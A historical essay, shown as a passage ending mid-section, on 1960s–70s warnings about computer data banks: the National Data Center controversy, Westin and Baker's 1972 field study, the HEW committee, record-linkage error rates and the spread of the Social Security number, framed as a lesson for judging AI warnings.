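# Were the Computer Privacy Warnings of the 1960s and 1970s Right, and What Does Their Record Say About AI Warnings?

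## The National Data Center dispute and what the critics predicted

In the 1960s and 1970s, American legislators, lawyers, journalists and engineers warned that computers would let governments and companies use people's records to watch and control them. Some expected officials to combine scattered files into life histories. Others worried about police, credit bureaus and employers, or about errors in files going undetected. A few thought free society was at stake. Enough time has passed to check these predictions, and the result bears on the current argument over whether warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are another panic about new technology.

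Many of the American warnings were about one proposal, the National Data Center. In 1965 a group of economists asked the federal government to set up the center to store government statistical data in one place for research. Critics soon called it the National Data Bank. By 1970 the government had stopped planning the center.

### Records and computers around 1965

Computers of the period filled rooms, and only large organizations used them, according to History News Network's *America's Privacy Policy*. The government stored much of its machine-readable information on punched cards, which used patterns of holes to represent letters and numbers, a technique Herman Hollerith had developed for the 1890 census. Magnetic tape was replacing the cards, and one reel held as much as 100,000 cards, according to Yorsz (1976), in *A Study of the Movement for a National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)*,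 an MIT thesis based on interviews with eight people involved in the dispute.

The change from cards to tape mattered for privacy. Agencies used to destroy old cards to make room for new ones. Tape removed that need and made it practical for one agency to send its files to another. Hoffman's survey of the technical literature, *Computers and Privacy*, quoted a forecast that laser scanning would fit a twenty-page file on each of 200 million Americans onto a single reel, and that keeping data might then cost less than throwing it away.

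People at the time used "data bank" to mean a large computerized store of records, often about named individuals. The historian Igo (2015), in *The Beginnings of the End of Privacy*, cites a 1971 magazine definition of it as a general collection of data not tied to one set of questions. A dossier is a file that gathers information about one person from many sources. Function creep is the use of data, or of a whole system, for purposes beyond the original one.

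Record linkage, the joining of records from different files that concern the same person, was central to the dispute. Yorsz gives the example of an economist who wants to know how many years' income families at different income levels spend on a house. One agency has a tape of names, addresses and incomes for a city, and another has names, addresses and house values. The economist has no interest in any particular family, but the only way to get the answer is to match the two tapes family by family and then take averages. So the names, or numbers standing for them, have to stay in the files until the matching is done. Matching can also go wrong because people move, change their names or misspell them on forms. If there are two John Smiths, the program either discards both or pairs them arbitrarily.

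Once records are linked, an economist can average the matched file to produce a statistic, and an official can look up a single row of the same file and have a small dossier.

### A plan by economists

Accounts differ on how the data center began. Holt's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* gives a common version, in which President Lyndon Johnson proposed it in 1965 as part of the Great Society, his program of social reform. Accounts that draw on interviews and the Budget Bureau's own files put the events in a different order.

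The proposal for a National Data Center came out of economists' complaints about poor access to data. Richard Ruggles, a Yale economist and Ford Foundation consultant, had argued that the quality and availability of federal statistics were a problem for research. The foundation offered the American Economic Association money to address it. The association passed the question to the Social Science Research Council, a body that organizes academic research, which put Ruggles in charge of a committee. Its members spent three years visiting federal agencies. In April 1965 they reported that 20 agencies held over 600 major data sets on about 100 million cards and 30,000 tapes, according to *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013), a history written at the Census Bureau. Researchers often could not find out what data existed, let alone use it. The committee asked the Bureau of the Budget, part of the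 president's executive office, to create a center that would take copies of agencies' tapes and run analyses for scholars. The proposal for the center took up less than two of the report's fifteen pages.

Reformers had made the same complaint since the nineteenth century and asked for a more centralized statistical system, with little effect. Yorsz notes that the three biggest statistical agencies' share of spending on major federal statistical programs fell from 92 percent in 1934 to 60 percent by 1966. The new factor was the computer, which made it affordable to combine files that agencies had collected separately.

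The Budget Bureau hired Edgar Dunn, a former Commerce Department official, to review the proposal for less than $12,000. Dunn agreed with Ruggles about the problem but not the remedy. Dunn argued that bringing incompatible files into one building would achieve little. The files needed common formats so that users could link records across them, and most could then stay where they were. But Dunn's report of late 1965 also recommended collecting 9,000 tapes as a starting archive. *The Federal Data Center* (Chartrand, 1968), a Library of Congress account written during the dispute, puts the cost at about $260,000 and lists the main contents as 5,300 reels from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and 1,900 reels of Social Security data. Dunn later explained that the point was to rescue tapes before agencies destroyed them. Readers in Congress saw the archive as the first installment of something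 much bigger. They also noticed Dunn's remark that the Budget Bureau could probably pay for it out of existing funds, which meant it would not have to ask Congress for the money.

In December 1965, the Johnson White House announced a task force under the economist Carl Kaysen to study the matter further. A month earlier, the budget director, Charles Schultze, had told the president that a data center would help in planning Great Society programs. Holt's version is therefore partly right, since the White House backed the idea in part for that reason. But by December the proposal was already eight months old, it came from academics, and it concerned research data. Even Gallagher's subcommittee, which led the attack in the House of Representatives, acknowledged that nobody had yet proposed a personal data bank, though it said many people saw the center as a first step toward one.

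In October 1966, Kaysen's group recommended that the center assemble all the large bodies of demographic, economic and social data the government produced and integrate them as far as feasible. Ruggles was the main author of the group's report. The group took no account of Morris Hansen, the Census Bureau's chief statistician, who thought matching data on such a scale was expensive and unnecessary.

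### The hearings and the end of the plan

By then Congress had held the decisive hearings. Dunn testified in June 1966 before a Senate subcommittee, led by Edward Long of Missouri, that was mainly investigating wiretapping. From July 26 to 28, Cornelius Gallagher, a Democrat from New Jersey, held hearings on the data center in the House Special Subcommittee on Invasion of Privacy.

The planners handled the dispute badly. Neither Ruggles nor Dunn had discussed privacy at any length in their reports. When asked why, Raymond Bowman, the Budget Bureau official responsible for statistics, said those involved "sort of assumed that it really didn't have to be discussed." Bowman could not say which files would go into the center, and did not seem to know about the 9,000 tapes. Dunn had written to colleagues in June that he had no idea what had started the controversy. He later called the thin treatment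 of privacy "a gigantic oversight."

The newspapers were almost all hostile. The Wall Street Journal ran an article in favor, then an editorial against. The New York Times wrote of an "Orwellian nightmare," and the Chicago Sentinel imagined officials calling up lists of Zionists, pacifists or Roman Catholics at the push of a button.

The Budget Bureau retreated in stages. In February 1967 Schultze agreed with Gallagher that the center would hold only statistical summaries and samples. Bowman told the Joint Economic Committee, the only committee in Congress to support a center, that it would contain no complete files on the whole population. Long held more hearings in March 1967 and February 1968. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the plan until experts had fully explored how to protect privacy. Two years later the bureau's successor, the Office of Management and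 Budget, was no longer working on it.

Yorsz, who relied on the participants' memories, says the plan effectively died in the autumn of 1966. Kraus found in the archives that officials were still circulating a draft bill in May 1968. Both can be true, since officials kept working on the plan for a while after political support collapsed. The hearings and the press did the most to defeat the plan, but its support was weak anyway. Bowman had never been keen, the Census Bureau had doubts, the Vietnam War was draining the administration's energy, and the government elected in 1968 disliked centralization. Any claim that the critics prevented something has to take all this into account.

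### Statistics or intelligence

The planners' best argument relied on the difference between statistical systems, which produce figures about groups, and intelligence systems, which produce information about named individuals. Both may contain names, but Dunn told Congress in 1967 that people would feel "much less temptation to pervert a statistical system" than critics supposed. The planners could point to the Census Bureau, which held personal answers from the whole country under a strict confidentiality law, and whose officials could say that there had been no scandal over misuse. Congress could put the data center under a similar law. Ruggles added that centralizing files might even improve protection where agencies were careless with them.

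Doing nothing also had a drawback. The government was starting programs on poverty, schools and health with little idea of how income, housing and employment were related in actual households, though its files already held the data. Kaysen weighed the two sides openly and judged the dangers unlikely enough that better understanding and policy outweighed them.

Gallagher told the House that his concern was "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by," while pressure mounted to add more information about individuals. He did not accuse the planners of bad intentions, but he was predicting function creep, and assurances about the center's present purposes did not address that. In a 1967 speech he also listed five immediate threats: errors in the data, distortions from technical faults, misuse by staff, misuse by people connecting remotely, and breaches of confidentiality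 rules.

On the last day of the July hearings, Frank Horton, a Republican member from New York, asked the engineer Paul Baran whether Congress could require a computer that would give out only statistics. In the transcript extracts in *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), Baran replies that this might work if one knew every future question in advance, but that otherwise the data has to stay in raw form. He thought safeguards could make misuse difficult, but that "foolproof" was too strong a word.

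That answer weakens the planners' case considerably. If a statistical center has to keep raw, linkable records, only rules and habits separate it from an intelligence system, so the case depends on whether those would hold. The planners' evidence that they would came from one agency with one mission and a strong law. By contrast, more than half of the reels the center would have started with were tax records, and Congress knew the IRS's record on confidentiality, which Yorsz calls abysmal. Yorsz also observes that the statisticians never considered how their traditions might change inside a new central organization.

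Gallagher's argument also had a weakness, because it applies to any large file and includes no estimate of how likely the change is or how long it would take. Stopping the center would not necessarily have stopped the danger, either. T. J. Vander Noot, of the Economic Council of Canada, pointed out in 1968 that the plan raised no new problem of confidentiality and only combined the existing ones. Look magazine, writing from the critics' side, argued the same year that if agencies could already match each other's files, a data center existed in practice. Gallagher came close to conceding this in 1970, when he said that slightly less ambitious versions of the center were already in operation.

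### The people who gave the warnings

Vance Packard, a journalist and popular sociologist, described surveillance by employers, businesses and government in his 1964 bestseller *The Naked Society*. Myron Brenton's *The Privacy Invaders*, published the same year, dealt largely with business. Packard was the first witness at Gallagher's hearings, where he offered the hunch that an American Big Brother would turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather than a seeker of power.

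Alan Westin, a professor at Columbia University, wrote *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), which defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. He later directed the national study of data banks that Computers and Automation (1973) summarized. Arthur Miller, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wrote the Atlantic magazine's November 1967 cover story, *The National Data Center and Personal Privacy*, and the book *The Assault on Privacy* (1971). In the article, Miller listed benefits of computers, including remote access to medical knowledge, and predicted that satellites and lasers would link computer systems.

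Sam Ervin, a Democratic senator from North Carolina, chaired the Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights and argued in 1974 that Congress had to act before new systems produced widespread abuses. Baran worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with many military contracts, and helped design the kind of network the internet runs on. He was the only one of these six who built such systems, and he also gave the committee a list of technical safeguards.

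### What the government already held

During the dispute, Long's Senate subcommittee surveyed the agencies in 1966 and reported in 1967 that they held more than three billion records on individuals. According to Igo, these included 264 million criminal histories, 280 million mental health records and 916 million profiles on alcoholism and drug addiction. The country had about 200 million people, so these cannot be counts of people. The subcommittee concluded that much of the information the agencies collected was irrelevant to their work and that some confidentiality rules were not followed in practice.

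Ervin's subcommittee surveyed agencies again between 1971 and 1974 and found 858 data banks with more than 1.25 billion records. This does not show a decline from three billion, because the two surveys counted different things and the second depended on agencies that did not want to answer. Some never replied, and Ervin complained that getting information from others "was like pulling teeth." After the Privacy Act of 1974 required agencies to publish lists of their record systems, the total passed 8,000. That count also used its own definition, but it suggests that senators in 1974 did not know how many systems they were trying to regulate.

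The public shared some of the unease. In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an umbrella group for computing associations, carried out a national opinion survey with Time. Igo reports that 53 percent of respondents believed that someone might use computerized files to destroy individual freedoms, and 58 percent expected computers to be used to keep people under surveillance in the future. The 53 percent may include people who thought such misuse unlikely, since they agreed only that it "might" happen. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), apparently a summary of the same survey, reports that a majority thought computers improved life. Most people in 1971 seem to have liked computers but distrusted some of the people who would run them. When the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing (1976) put similar questions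 to 843 Americans and Germans in 1975, it found more optimism than in 1971 about most uses of computers, with credit data banks a notable exception. About a third of its respondents had training or experience in computing, so they were not representative of the public.

### How to judge the warnings

Readers keep rediscovering Miller's Atlantic article. Boing Boing's *Dangers of a giant national database* (2008) called it "eerily prescient," and Schneier's *1967 Article on Data Privacy and Security* (2008) used the same phrase that week. Government Executive's *When the Government Wanted a Database of Everyone's IQ* (2014) revisited it after the disclosures about the National Security Agency. Holt calls Gallagher "remarkably prescient," and History News Network applies the same phrase to the period's lawmakers and social critics in general.

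They may all be correct, but collections of this kind cannot show it. Someone who starts from a known event and searches old magazines for a matching sentence will nearly always find one, and will leave out the predictions that failed. Without those failures, readers can't tell whether the critics had insight or just made many predictions. Vague wording also makes matches easier to find. Miller wrote that a central computer "might become the heart of a government surveillance system," which fits many outcomes. A commenter on Schneier's post in 2008 matched the article to Real ID, the federal standard for identity cards. Six years later Government Executive matched it to a secretive government data center in Utah. A skeptic could be just as selective and cite the newspapers' talk of an American Gestapo to show that the critics were wrong.

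Many of the warnings were about what would happen if the government built the center. It never did, so the warnings, taken literally, remain untested. Testing them requires separating the mechanism, such as the joining of files, from the center itself, and then asking who the critics expected to do it and by when. The planners' assurances should be tested the same way, because Kaysen and Dunn were making predictions too.

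Each warning gets one of five verdicts. A warning was *wrong* if the harm did not occur and precautions do not explain why. It was *right* if the people it named caused the harm, roughly in the way it described and at about the time it implied. It was *early* if the harm came about in the way described but much later than implied. The verdict is *right harm, wrong actor* if the harm occurred but someone the warning did not name was mainly responsible. The harm was *averted* if it did not occur, or came late, because people acted on the warning.

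The last verdict is the easiest to abuse, since it can excuse any prediction that failed. It requires evidence of a particular decision and some reason to think that things would have gone differently without that decision. "Early" is hard to judge because the warnings almost never came with dates. One has to infer the timing from what the speaker treated as close at hand. Different parts of a warning can also receive different verdicts.

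Five claims recur often enough to test. The joining of files also worried people outside the United States. *Threats to Privacy Computer Data Banks Will Collect and Store Dossiers*, a New Zealand newspaper report on the spread of computers in British local government, called it perhaps the greatest menace of all to individual privacy. The claim about free society is the hardest to define because it varied in strength. Senator Barry Goldwater said that the data center would give the White House the power of a police state, while Jerome Wiesner, the provost of MIT, warned only that an "information tyranny" could develop unless lawmakers and courts updated the basic safeguards for privacy (*Computers and Automation*, 1971).

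| Claim | Who made it, and where it is recorded | Who would do the harm | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined files | Gallagher in 1968: small data centers "can be linked" (Holt) | Welfare departments, credit bureaus, hospitals, police | None; compared with early railroads, which took "a number of years" to connect |
| Political surveillance | Representative Jackson Betts: a data center could serve to "persecute or prosecute its detractors" (Chartrand) | An overzealous federal official or an autocratic government | None |
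| Commercial dossiers | Brenton in 1964: "Big Brother in civilian clothes" (Igo) | Employers, banks, insurers, telephone companies, marketers | Already happening in 1964 |
| Errors and leaks | Gallagher in 1967: the list of five threats (Kraus) | The center's staff, remote users, faulty machines | None; from the center's opening |
| End of a free society | House subcommittee in 1968: constant surveillance is "not an atmosphere in which freedom can long survive" (Holt); Wiesner in 1971, if the law did not change (Computers and Automation) | Mainly the federal government | None |

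## The first field test of the warnings, 1969 to 1972

From 1969 to 1972, while Congress was still debating data banks, Alan Westin directed a study that examined some of them to see how computers were affecting record keeping. The study was conducted under the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on scientific questions. Westin and Michael Baker, who taught sociology at Brooklyn College, published the results in 1972 as *Databanks in a Free Society*. They found that most of the changes the critics feared were not happening yet. How far this counts against the warnings depends on why the changes had not happened and when the critics expected them.

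### How the project worked

The Russell Sage Foundation paid for the project with grants of $164,000. According to Westin's summary in Computers and Automation, seven scholars collected documents on computerized record systems in more than 500 government agencies and private organizations. They received over 1,500 replies to a national mail survey, interviewed people at computer companies, unions and civil liberties groups, and gathered material on 23 other countries.

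The best evidence came from visits to 55 of the most advanced computer users in fields that handle sensitive records. The book profiles 14 of them in detail, including the Social Security Administration, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, the Kansas City police, Bank of America, the credit bureau TRW Credit Data and the Mormon church. Each profile describes how the organization kept records before it had computers, what changed afterwards, and what it planned for the next five years. Without the earlier history, a researcher who found unfair files at a credit bureau might have blamed the computer for something clerks had done for decades. It made sense to choose advanced users because, if computers made organizations more intrusive, the effect should have appeared there first.

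Westin was unlikely to play down the danger. He had written *Privacy and Freedom*, one of the leading warnings, and he chaired the American Civil Liberties Union's privacy committee. The project's advisory group included the critics Gallagher and Miller, the data center supporters Ruggles and Dunn, and a vice president of IBM. They advised the staff but did not write the report, so being members doesn't mean they agreed with it.

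### What had not changed

The project tested several fears that people often ran together.

| What people feared computers would do | What Westin and Baker found in most of the organizations they visited |
|---|---|
| Lead organizations to collect more detailed and intrusive information | Organizations kept the collection policies they had before |
| Merge a person's separate files | Nobody had achieved the "total" consolidation that some organizations had announced in the 1960s |
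| Spread confidential data to new recipients | Sharing still followed the law and custom of each field |
| Make it harder to see, correct or erase a record | Existing rights carried over; where people had none, computers made things neither better nor worse |
| Make decisions more impersonal and more dependent on the file | Where this was a problem, it dated from the paper era |

Even the most computerized organizations still relied heavily on paper and kept their most sensitive information on it. This helps explain the other findings, because a computer network could not spread a damaging report that existed only on paper.

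Westin criticized people who had claimed otherwise. He said managers had helped create "baseless concerns for privacy" by boasting about what their systems could do. Commentators on police computers, airline reservations and charge cards had done too little research and given the public a false picture. Westin and Baker thought this picture was dangerous as well as inaccurate. If people assume that surveillance is already established, they wrote, "we risk surrendering without a fight" the line between limited uses of computers and surveillance.

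Three decades later, in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*, Westin (2003) attributed the lack of change mainly to expensive processing and storage, limited software, and organizations' guarding of their databases as competitive assets. Computing was already getting steadily cheaper in the early 1970s, but a bank's reluctance to give its customer list to a rival could outlast any fall in prices. That reluctance might disappear, however, if sharing became profitable.

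### What had changed

Computers did let many organizations keep more complete and current records, answer questions about a person faster, and make more use of their existing files. Networks between organizations that had long exchanged data grew dramatically. Some large databases would have been impossible to run on paper. Westin named police systems, national credit reporting and charge cards among the areas where these changes had already taken effect.

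Those exceptions matter because some organizations affect far more people than others, and Westin was counting organizations when he wrote that the "overwhelming majority" had not changed in the ways people feared. By his later account, credit bureaus had files on 110 million consumers, and the industry had begun to automate them in the late 1960s. So the study could be right about most organizations even though a large share of American adults had records in an industry that was changing quickly.

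Westin described the changes mainly as gains in efficiency. But greater efficiency may also shift the balance between an organization and the people in its files, and a federal committee took up that question a year later.

### The 1973 committee on what cheap access does

Elliot Richardson, the secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), appointed the committee, which first met in the spring of 1972. Willis Ware of RAND chaired it when it reported. Its members included Miller and the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, but also people who ran large record systems. Probably most of the members felt no urgency at first, according to the preface to HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973). They changed their minds as they heard more than 100 witnesses.

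People mostly remember the report for its fair information practices, such as a ban on secret record systems. In one chapter, *Latent Effects of Computer-Based Record Keeping*, the committee identified three effects of computers on how organizations behave. Computers let an organization process more data, make that data easier to reach from inside and outside the organization, and put records in the hands of technicians who have little contact with the people supplying or using the information.

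The first effect came partly from cost. It was expensive to design a system, write the programs and convert paper files, so managers had good reason to spread the expense over as much data as possible. They also had reason to skimp on anything that did not help the system run, such as room for an explanation that fitted none of the boxes on a form. The resulting systems could be hard to change. In France, a computer center that paid family allowances to 700,000 families around Paris broke down when the rates changed, and officials had to go back to manual work to clear the backlog.

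The committee called the second effect "dragnet behavior," meaning a search of everyone to find a few. Its example was the National Driver Register, a federal file of people whose licenses a state had denied or withdrawn. Before the register, a state had to ask all the other states about an applicant, so officials usually did it only when they were suspicious. With the register, most states found it easier to put every application on tape and check them all against it.

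The loose matching produced about 5,000 possible matches a day, which manual screening reduced to about 500. The operators estimated that three quarters of those were correct. By that estimate, about 125 people a day were wrongly matched and might have to prove that no state had taken away their license. At least one state put the full burden of proof on the applicant.

Searching had become easy enough to do for everyone, though nobody had given the register a new purpose and the states were not asking drivers more intrusive questions. Westin and Baker would probably have classed this as more extensive use of information already in the files, and therefore as efficiency. They disagreed with the committee less about the facts than about which facts deserved attention, and the committee listed *Databanks in a Free Society* among the reports whose concerns it shared.

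The third effect was on who made decisions. Data-processing staff benefited from any increase in the use of data, whether or not the increase was worthwhile, and they tended to treat policy questions as technical ones. For example, a programmer saw a single identification number for each person as a way to prevent matching errors. But if every organization used the same number, the organizations with an interest in controlling some group of people could all find out when a person had dealt with any one of them.

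The committee's most detailed case was a health records system that an HEW agency ran on a Native American reservation in the Southwest. It covered about 14,000 people, noted every contact with a clinic and showed doctors which tests a patient had missed. The committee thought it would be hard to argue that the patients would be better off without it. But staff could also use the records to pressure patients into tests. If someone with a history of emotional disorder came in with a scratched wrist and said it was an accident, the record might affect whether the clinic sent that person home or committed them as a suicide risk. The program had humane aims, but it still showed function creep, since its "high risk" categories had been added after it began little more than three years earlier.

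The committee agreed with Westin that a national master file was unlikely soon. It called the possibility "currently remote," because agencies' files had incompatible structures and often lacked enough information to match people with certainty. It also doubted that anyone could justify the cost. But it said some existing systems already had part of the power of a national data bank.

The sociologist James Rule started from organizations rather than computers. His *Private Lives and Public Surveillance* (1973) compared police records, driver licensing and National Insurance in Britain with credit reporting and a bank credit card in the United States. Billikopf (1975) reviewed the American edition, subtitled *Social Control in the Computer Age*. A later academic paper, *How the Marriage of Management and Computing Intensifies the Struggle for Personal Privacy*, counts the book among the classics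 and says it emphasizes organizations' mandates to enforce norms of behavior.

Westin and Baker found that organizations carried their old policies over to the computer. Rule's emphasis makes this finding less comforting. If a lender's policy was to check up on customers as thoroughly as it could afford, it would check more as checks got cheaper, even under the same policy. Comparing written policies from before and after computerization would not show this increase.

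### Contemporaries who thought the fears mistaken

Some people thought the public misunderstood computers. The 1969 Washington Post column *The 'Mysterious' Computer Will Not Abet Witch-Hunts* compared awe of computers to the awe that the first written records must have inspired. It argued that people were making the computer "a scapegoat for social ills that stem from human venality." The columnist saw no tangible evidence that processing personal data by computer made political witch-hunts more likely, and wrote that the most a computer could have done for Hitler was "to reduce the administrative costs of butchery."

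That example weakens the columnist's case, because administrative cost is one limit on how many people a government can pursue, and lower costs led states to search the driver register for every applicant. The columnist's stronger argument was that law and political tradition mattered more than any particular machine. But the evidence for trusting them was the Census Bureau's reputation for confidentiality in 1969. Like the data center's planners, the columnist was generalizing from one agency. The columnist also wanted changes, objecting to secret exchanges of tax data and proposing to move the census out of the executive branch.

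In the Duquesne Law Review's *Book Reviews*, Andrew Farley (1973) praised much of the HEW report but attacked its opposition to a universal identification number. He argued that such numbers would reduce errors and duplication and that most European countries had used them for at least a decade. He called further delay "contemporary Ludditism." He also argued that the dangers would largely disappear if Congress first put the committee's principles into effect.

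Westin took a similar view of the machines but drew a different lesson. "Man is still in charge of the machines," he and Baker wrote, and organizations' policies determined what they collected and shared. Because policies can change quickly, people needed their protections written into law, though anyone who wanted to calm the public could also quote that sentence.

### The forecast for the rest of the 1970s

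Westin and Baker foresaw no development in the rest of the 1970s that would change the basic technical, organizational and political considerations. Computers would become cheaper and more reliable without any "radical departure" from what they could already do. The most important change would be that organizations with computers could share data more easily and at lower cost, so they called clear legal limits on sharing "imperative." They also expected one or two large systems to dominate in each of several fields, including bank accounts, travel cards and airline reservations, and thought these systems would be inviting targets for investigators.

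It's fair to judge this forecast only up to 1979, and its technical part holds up well for those years. In *Electronic Record Systems and the Privacy Act*, a study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1986) described federal record systems as still largely on paper in 1974. By the mid-1980s, agencies reported that 42 percent of their systems were fully computerized and another 18 percent partly so. They had a few thousand microcomputers in 1980 and about 100,000 in 1985. These figures are rough, since the survey asked only about each agency's ten largest systems and the IRS, Army and Navy did not respond. Still, much of the change they show seems to have come after 1979.

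The warning about sharing was also right, since federal agencies were comparing whole files by computer before the decade ended. The political climate changed more than the forecast might suggest. Westin later wrote that Watergate and the abuses by the FBI and CIA helped make the Privacy Act of 1974 possible. But the forecast was about the effects of technology, so it did not cover political scandals. It was also not a daring forecast, because a prediction of continuity over seven years is usually right.

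Westin later remembered the study as bolder than it was. In 2003 he wrote that it had predicted that cheaper computing and better software would let organizations "in the later 1970s and beyond" automate far more personal information and potentially transform their decisions. His 1973 summary did mention a trend toward consolidation in criminal justice, credit and welfare, but it did not predict a transformation, and its passage on technology suggested the opposite.

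### What "not yet" can and cannot show

The study examined practice at the time, and it showed that anyone who said around 1970 that computers had already broken down the barriers between most organizations' files was wrong. The findings are also evidence against the idea that computers "inevitably" make organizations more intrusive, since advanced users had installed them without this happening. They are much weaker evidence about political surveillance, because none of the 14 organizations profiled was an intelligence agency, and officials planning to misuse files would have had little reason to tell visiting scholars.

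How strongly evidence counts against a prediction depends partly on when the predicted event is supposed to happen. Suppose a critic says that organizations will merge their files within a few years of buying computers. To use invented numbers, visits to 55 advanced users might have a 10 percent chance of finding little merging if the critic is right, and a 90 percent chance if the critic is wrong. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a piece of evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false. Here it is one to nine, so finding little merging would be strong evidence against the critic.

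Suppose a second critic says that organizations will merge files once storage and communication are cheap. Neither was cheap in 1972, so the visits might have an 85 percent chance of finding little merging if the critic is right and a 90 percent chance if the critic is wrong. The ratio of those chances is about 0.94, so finding little merging is almost no evidence against this claim.

Gallagher's undated warning was closer to the second kind, so Westin and Baker's findings barely test it, and no other survey could have refuted it. The HEW committee's warning was easier to test. The committee said that dossiers would become practical if designers built the ability to merge whole files into a group of systems from the outset, and that a universal number would make linking much easier. Later researchers could check whether those things happened, using the 1972 study for comparison. John Lees,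 reviewing the study for Creative Computing, called it a baseline for future work.

The committee was less careful about machine intelligence. It wrote that there was no evidence "to date" that anyone could build a computer able to take over anything people had not programmed it to take over. A few sentences later, it assumed that computers would not take control of anything on their own. People arguing about AI often make the same jump, treating something that has not happened yet as something that will not happen.

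Westin and Baker called 1973 to 1978 a critical period because organizations were computerizing more sensitive records and connecting more systems for instant access. Several welfare reform proposals would have authorized vast data collection with almost no rules on confidentiality. In testimony that appears in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), Westin told Congress that if it delayed action in 1974 and 1975, agencies would build major systems in ways that would be "extremely costly to alter," and that the public might eventually have to choose between its rights and uninterrupted services.

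On this argument, it is best to act before a survey can find the harm, because remedying it later is much harder. Taken alone, the argument would justify acting on any warning, even a false one. Westin's case was stronger because he could point to particular systems that agencies were planning or expanding, and to the missing rules. The Senate committee listed *Databanks in a Free Society* among the reports that supported its privacy bill, two years after Westin and Baker had found that most of the feared changes were not taking place.

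## Joining separate files into one record

Westin and Baker found in 1972 that organizations had barely begun to merge their files. Five years later federal agencies were comparing whole files by computer. By 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could check almost anyone with a Social Security number against records that other agencies had collected for other reasons. The basic technique changed little over that time, so something else must explain the delay.

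### How a program decides that two records match

Two files are easy to join when they share an identifier. If a welfare office and a payroll office both record Social Security numbers, a program can sort both files by number, read through them in parallel and pick out every number that appears in both. Computers could do this with reels of tape in the 1960s.

Records with the same Social Security number may still belong to different people. The number has no check digit, an extra digit calculated from the others that would expose a typing mistake, so a mistyped number often belongs to someone else. Some people also use the wrong number. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer in New York State put the real number of a secretary, Hilda Whitcher, on the sample cards in its wallets. According to the Social Security Administration, more than 40,000 people gave that number as their own over the years.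 Careful programs therefore also check the name and birth date.

Without a shared number, the program has only names, birth dates and addresses to go on. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, published the standard theory in 1969. For each field, the analyst estimates how often it agrees when two records belong to the same person, and how often it agrees by coincidence when they don't. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio. These figures are invented, for a fairly common name:

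| Field that agrees | Same person | Different people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 95% | 0.1% | 950 |
| First name | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| Full birth date | 95% | 0.004% | 23,750 |

If the fields are independent, the analyst multiplies the ratios, which gives about two billion. In a file of 200 million people that contains the right person once, the odds that a given record is the right one start at 1 to 200 million. Multiplying these odds by the combined ratio gives about 10 to 1, so about one in eleven of these matches is wrong even though every field agrees. For John Smith, with coincidence rates of 1 percent for the surname and 1.5 percent for the first name, the chance that the match is right falls to about 40 percent.

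The program then needs a cutoff. If it is too low, the program joins the records of two different people, which is a false match. If it is too high, the program fails to join two records of the same person, which is a missed match. Moving the cutoff reduces one error but increases the other, and only better data reduces both. An economist averaging incomes can tolerate a few false matches because they barely change the average, but a single false match can cause someone to lose a benefit.

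Small error rates also produce many errors when the file covers a whole country. A check that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of 200 million people makes 200,000 mistakes. How much an official should trust a flag depends on the base rate, here the share of people checked who are ineligible. If one person in 10,000 is ineligible and the check finds them all, it flags 20,000 people correctly and 200,000 by mistake, so only about 9 percent of the flags are right. Cutting the error rate to 0.01 percent would still leave half the flags wrong.

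### How one number spread

Soon after Congress passed the Social Security Act of 1935, the Social Security Board created the Social Security number so that employers could report workers' earnings. The Board's first regulation, in 1937, forbade staff to disclose anyone's records, according to the court opinion attached to the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026).

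In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt told federal agencies to use the Social Security number whenever they set up a new system for identifying people. Even so, Social Security cards carried the words "not for identification" from 1946 to 1972. The tax authorities adopted the number in the early 1960s, Medicare in 1965 and the armed forces later that decade. Congress required banks to collect it from customers in 1970, and in 1976 it let states use the number for taxes, welfare and driver's licenses.

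Congress never voted to create a universal identifier. Each agency found it cheaper to use a number people already had than to issue a new one, and each one that did made the number more useful to the next. When the HEW committee warned in 1973 that a universal number would make linking records much easier, much of the shift to a shared number had already happened.

### Why linking needs no central computer

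Agencies can link their files without the giant machine that newspapers imagined in 1966, which would have held records on everyone. One agency sends another a list of identification numbers, and the second agency's computer looks them up and sends back whatever it finds. Both files stay where they were. An official who can send such requests to ten agencies can assemble a dossier on anyone in a few seconds, and the dossier need not exist until someone asks for it.

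Dunn and Gallagher both understood this, but Congress and the press focused mostly on the proposed National Data Center, which would have had a director, a budget and annual hearings. A data exchange between two agencies needs only an agreement and some programming, so it is much easier to overlook.

### From welfare checks to Total Information Awareness

The first large federal matching program began in 1977. HEW, whose own committee had described dragnet searches four years earlier, compared welfare rolls with the federal payroll to find employees drawing benefits they were not entitled to. Joseph Califano, the secretary, called it Project Match. A lawyer at the Civil Service Commission objected that, at the matching stage, there was no sign that any particular employee had broken the law, but the commission eventually supplied the records. Agencies relied on an exception in the Privacy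 Act of 1974 for "routine use," meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which an agency collected the record.

The Office of Technology Assessment's 1986 study of federal record systems found that the number of computer matches had nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984, and that agencies had exchanged more than two billion records. It found no firm evidence on whether matching programs saved more than they cost. It also concluded that matching and networks were rapidly creating a national database in practice, with the Social Security number as its identifier. Congress responded in 1988 by requiring written agreements for many matches.

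These programs were limited to comparing particular files for a stated purpose, usually to check eligibility for a benefit. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a program without such limits called Total Information Awareness. It was led by John Poindexter, a former national security adviser. Its researchers wanted to find terrorists by searching for suspicious patterns across travel bookings, payments, medical records and other data about daily life. They planned to leave much of the data in its original databases and search it from outside.

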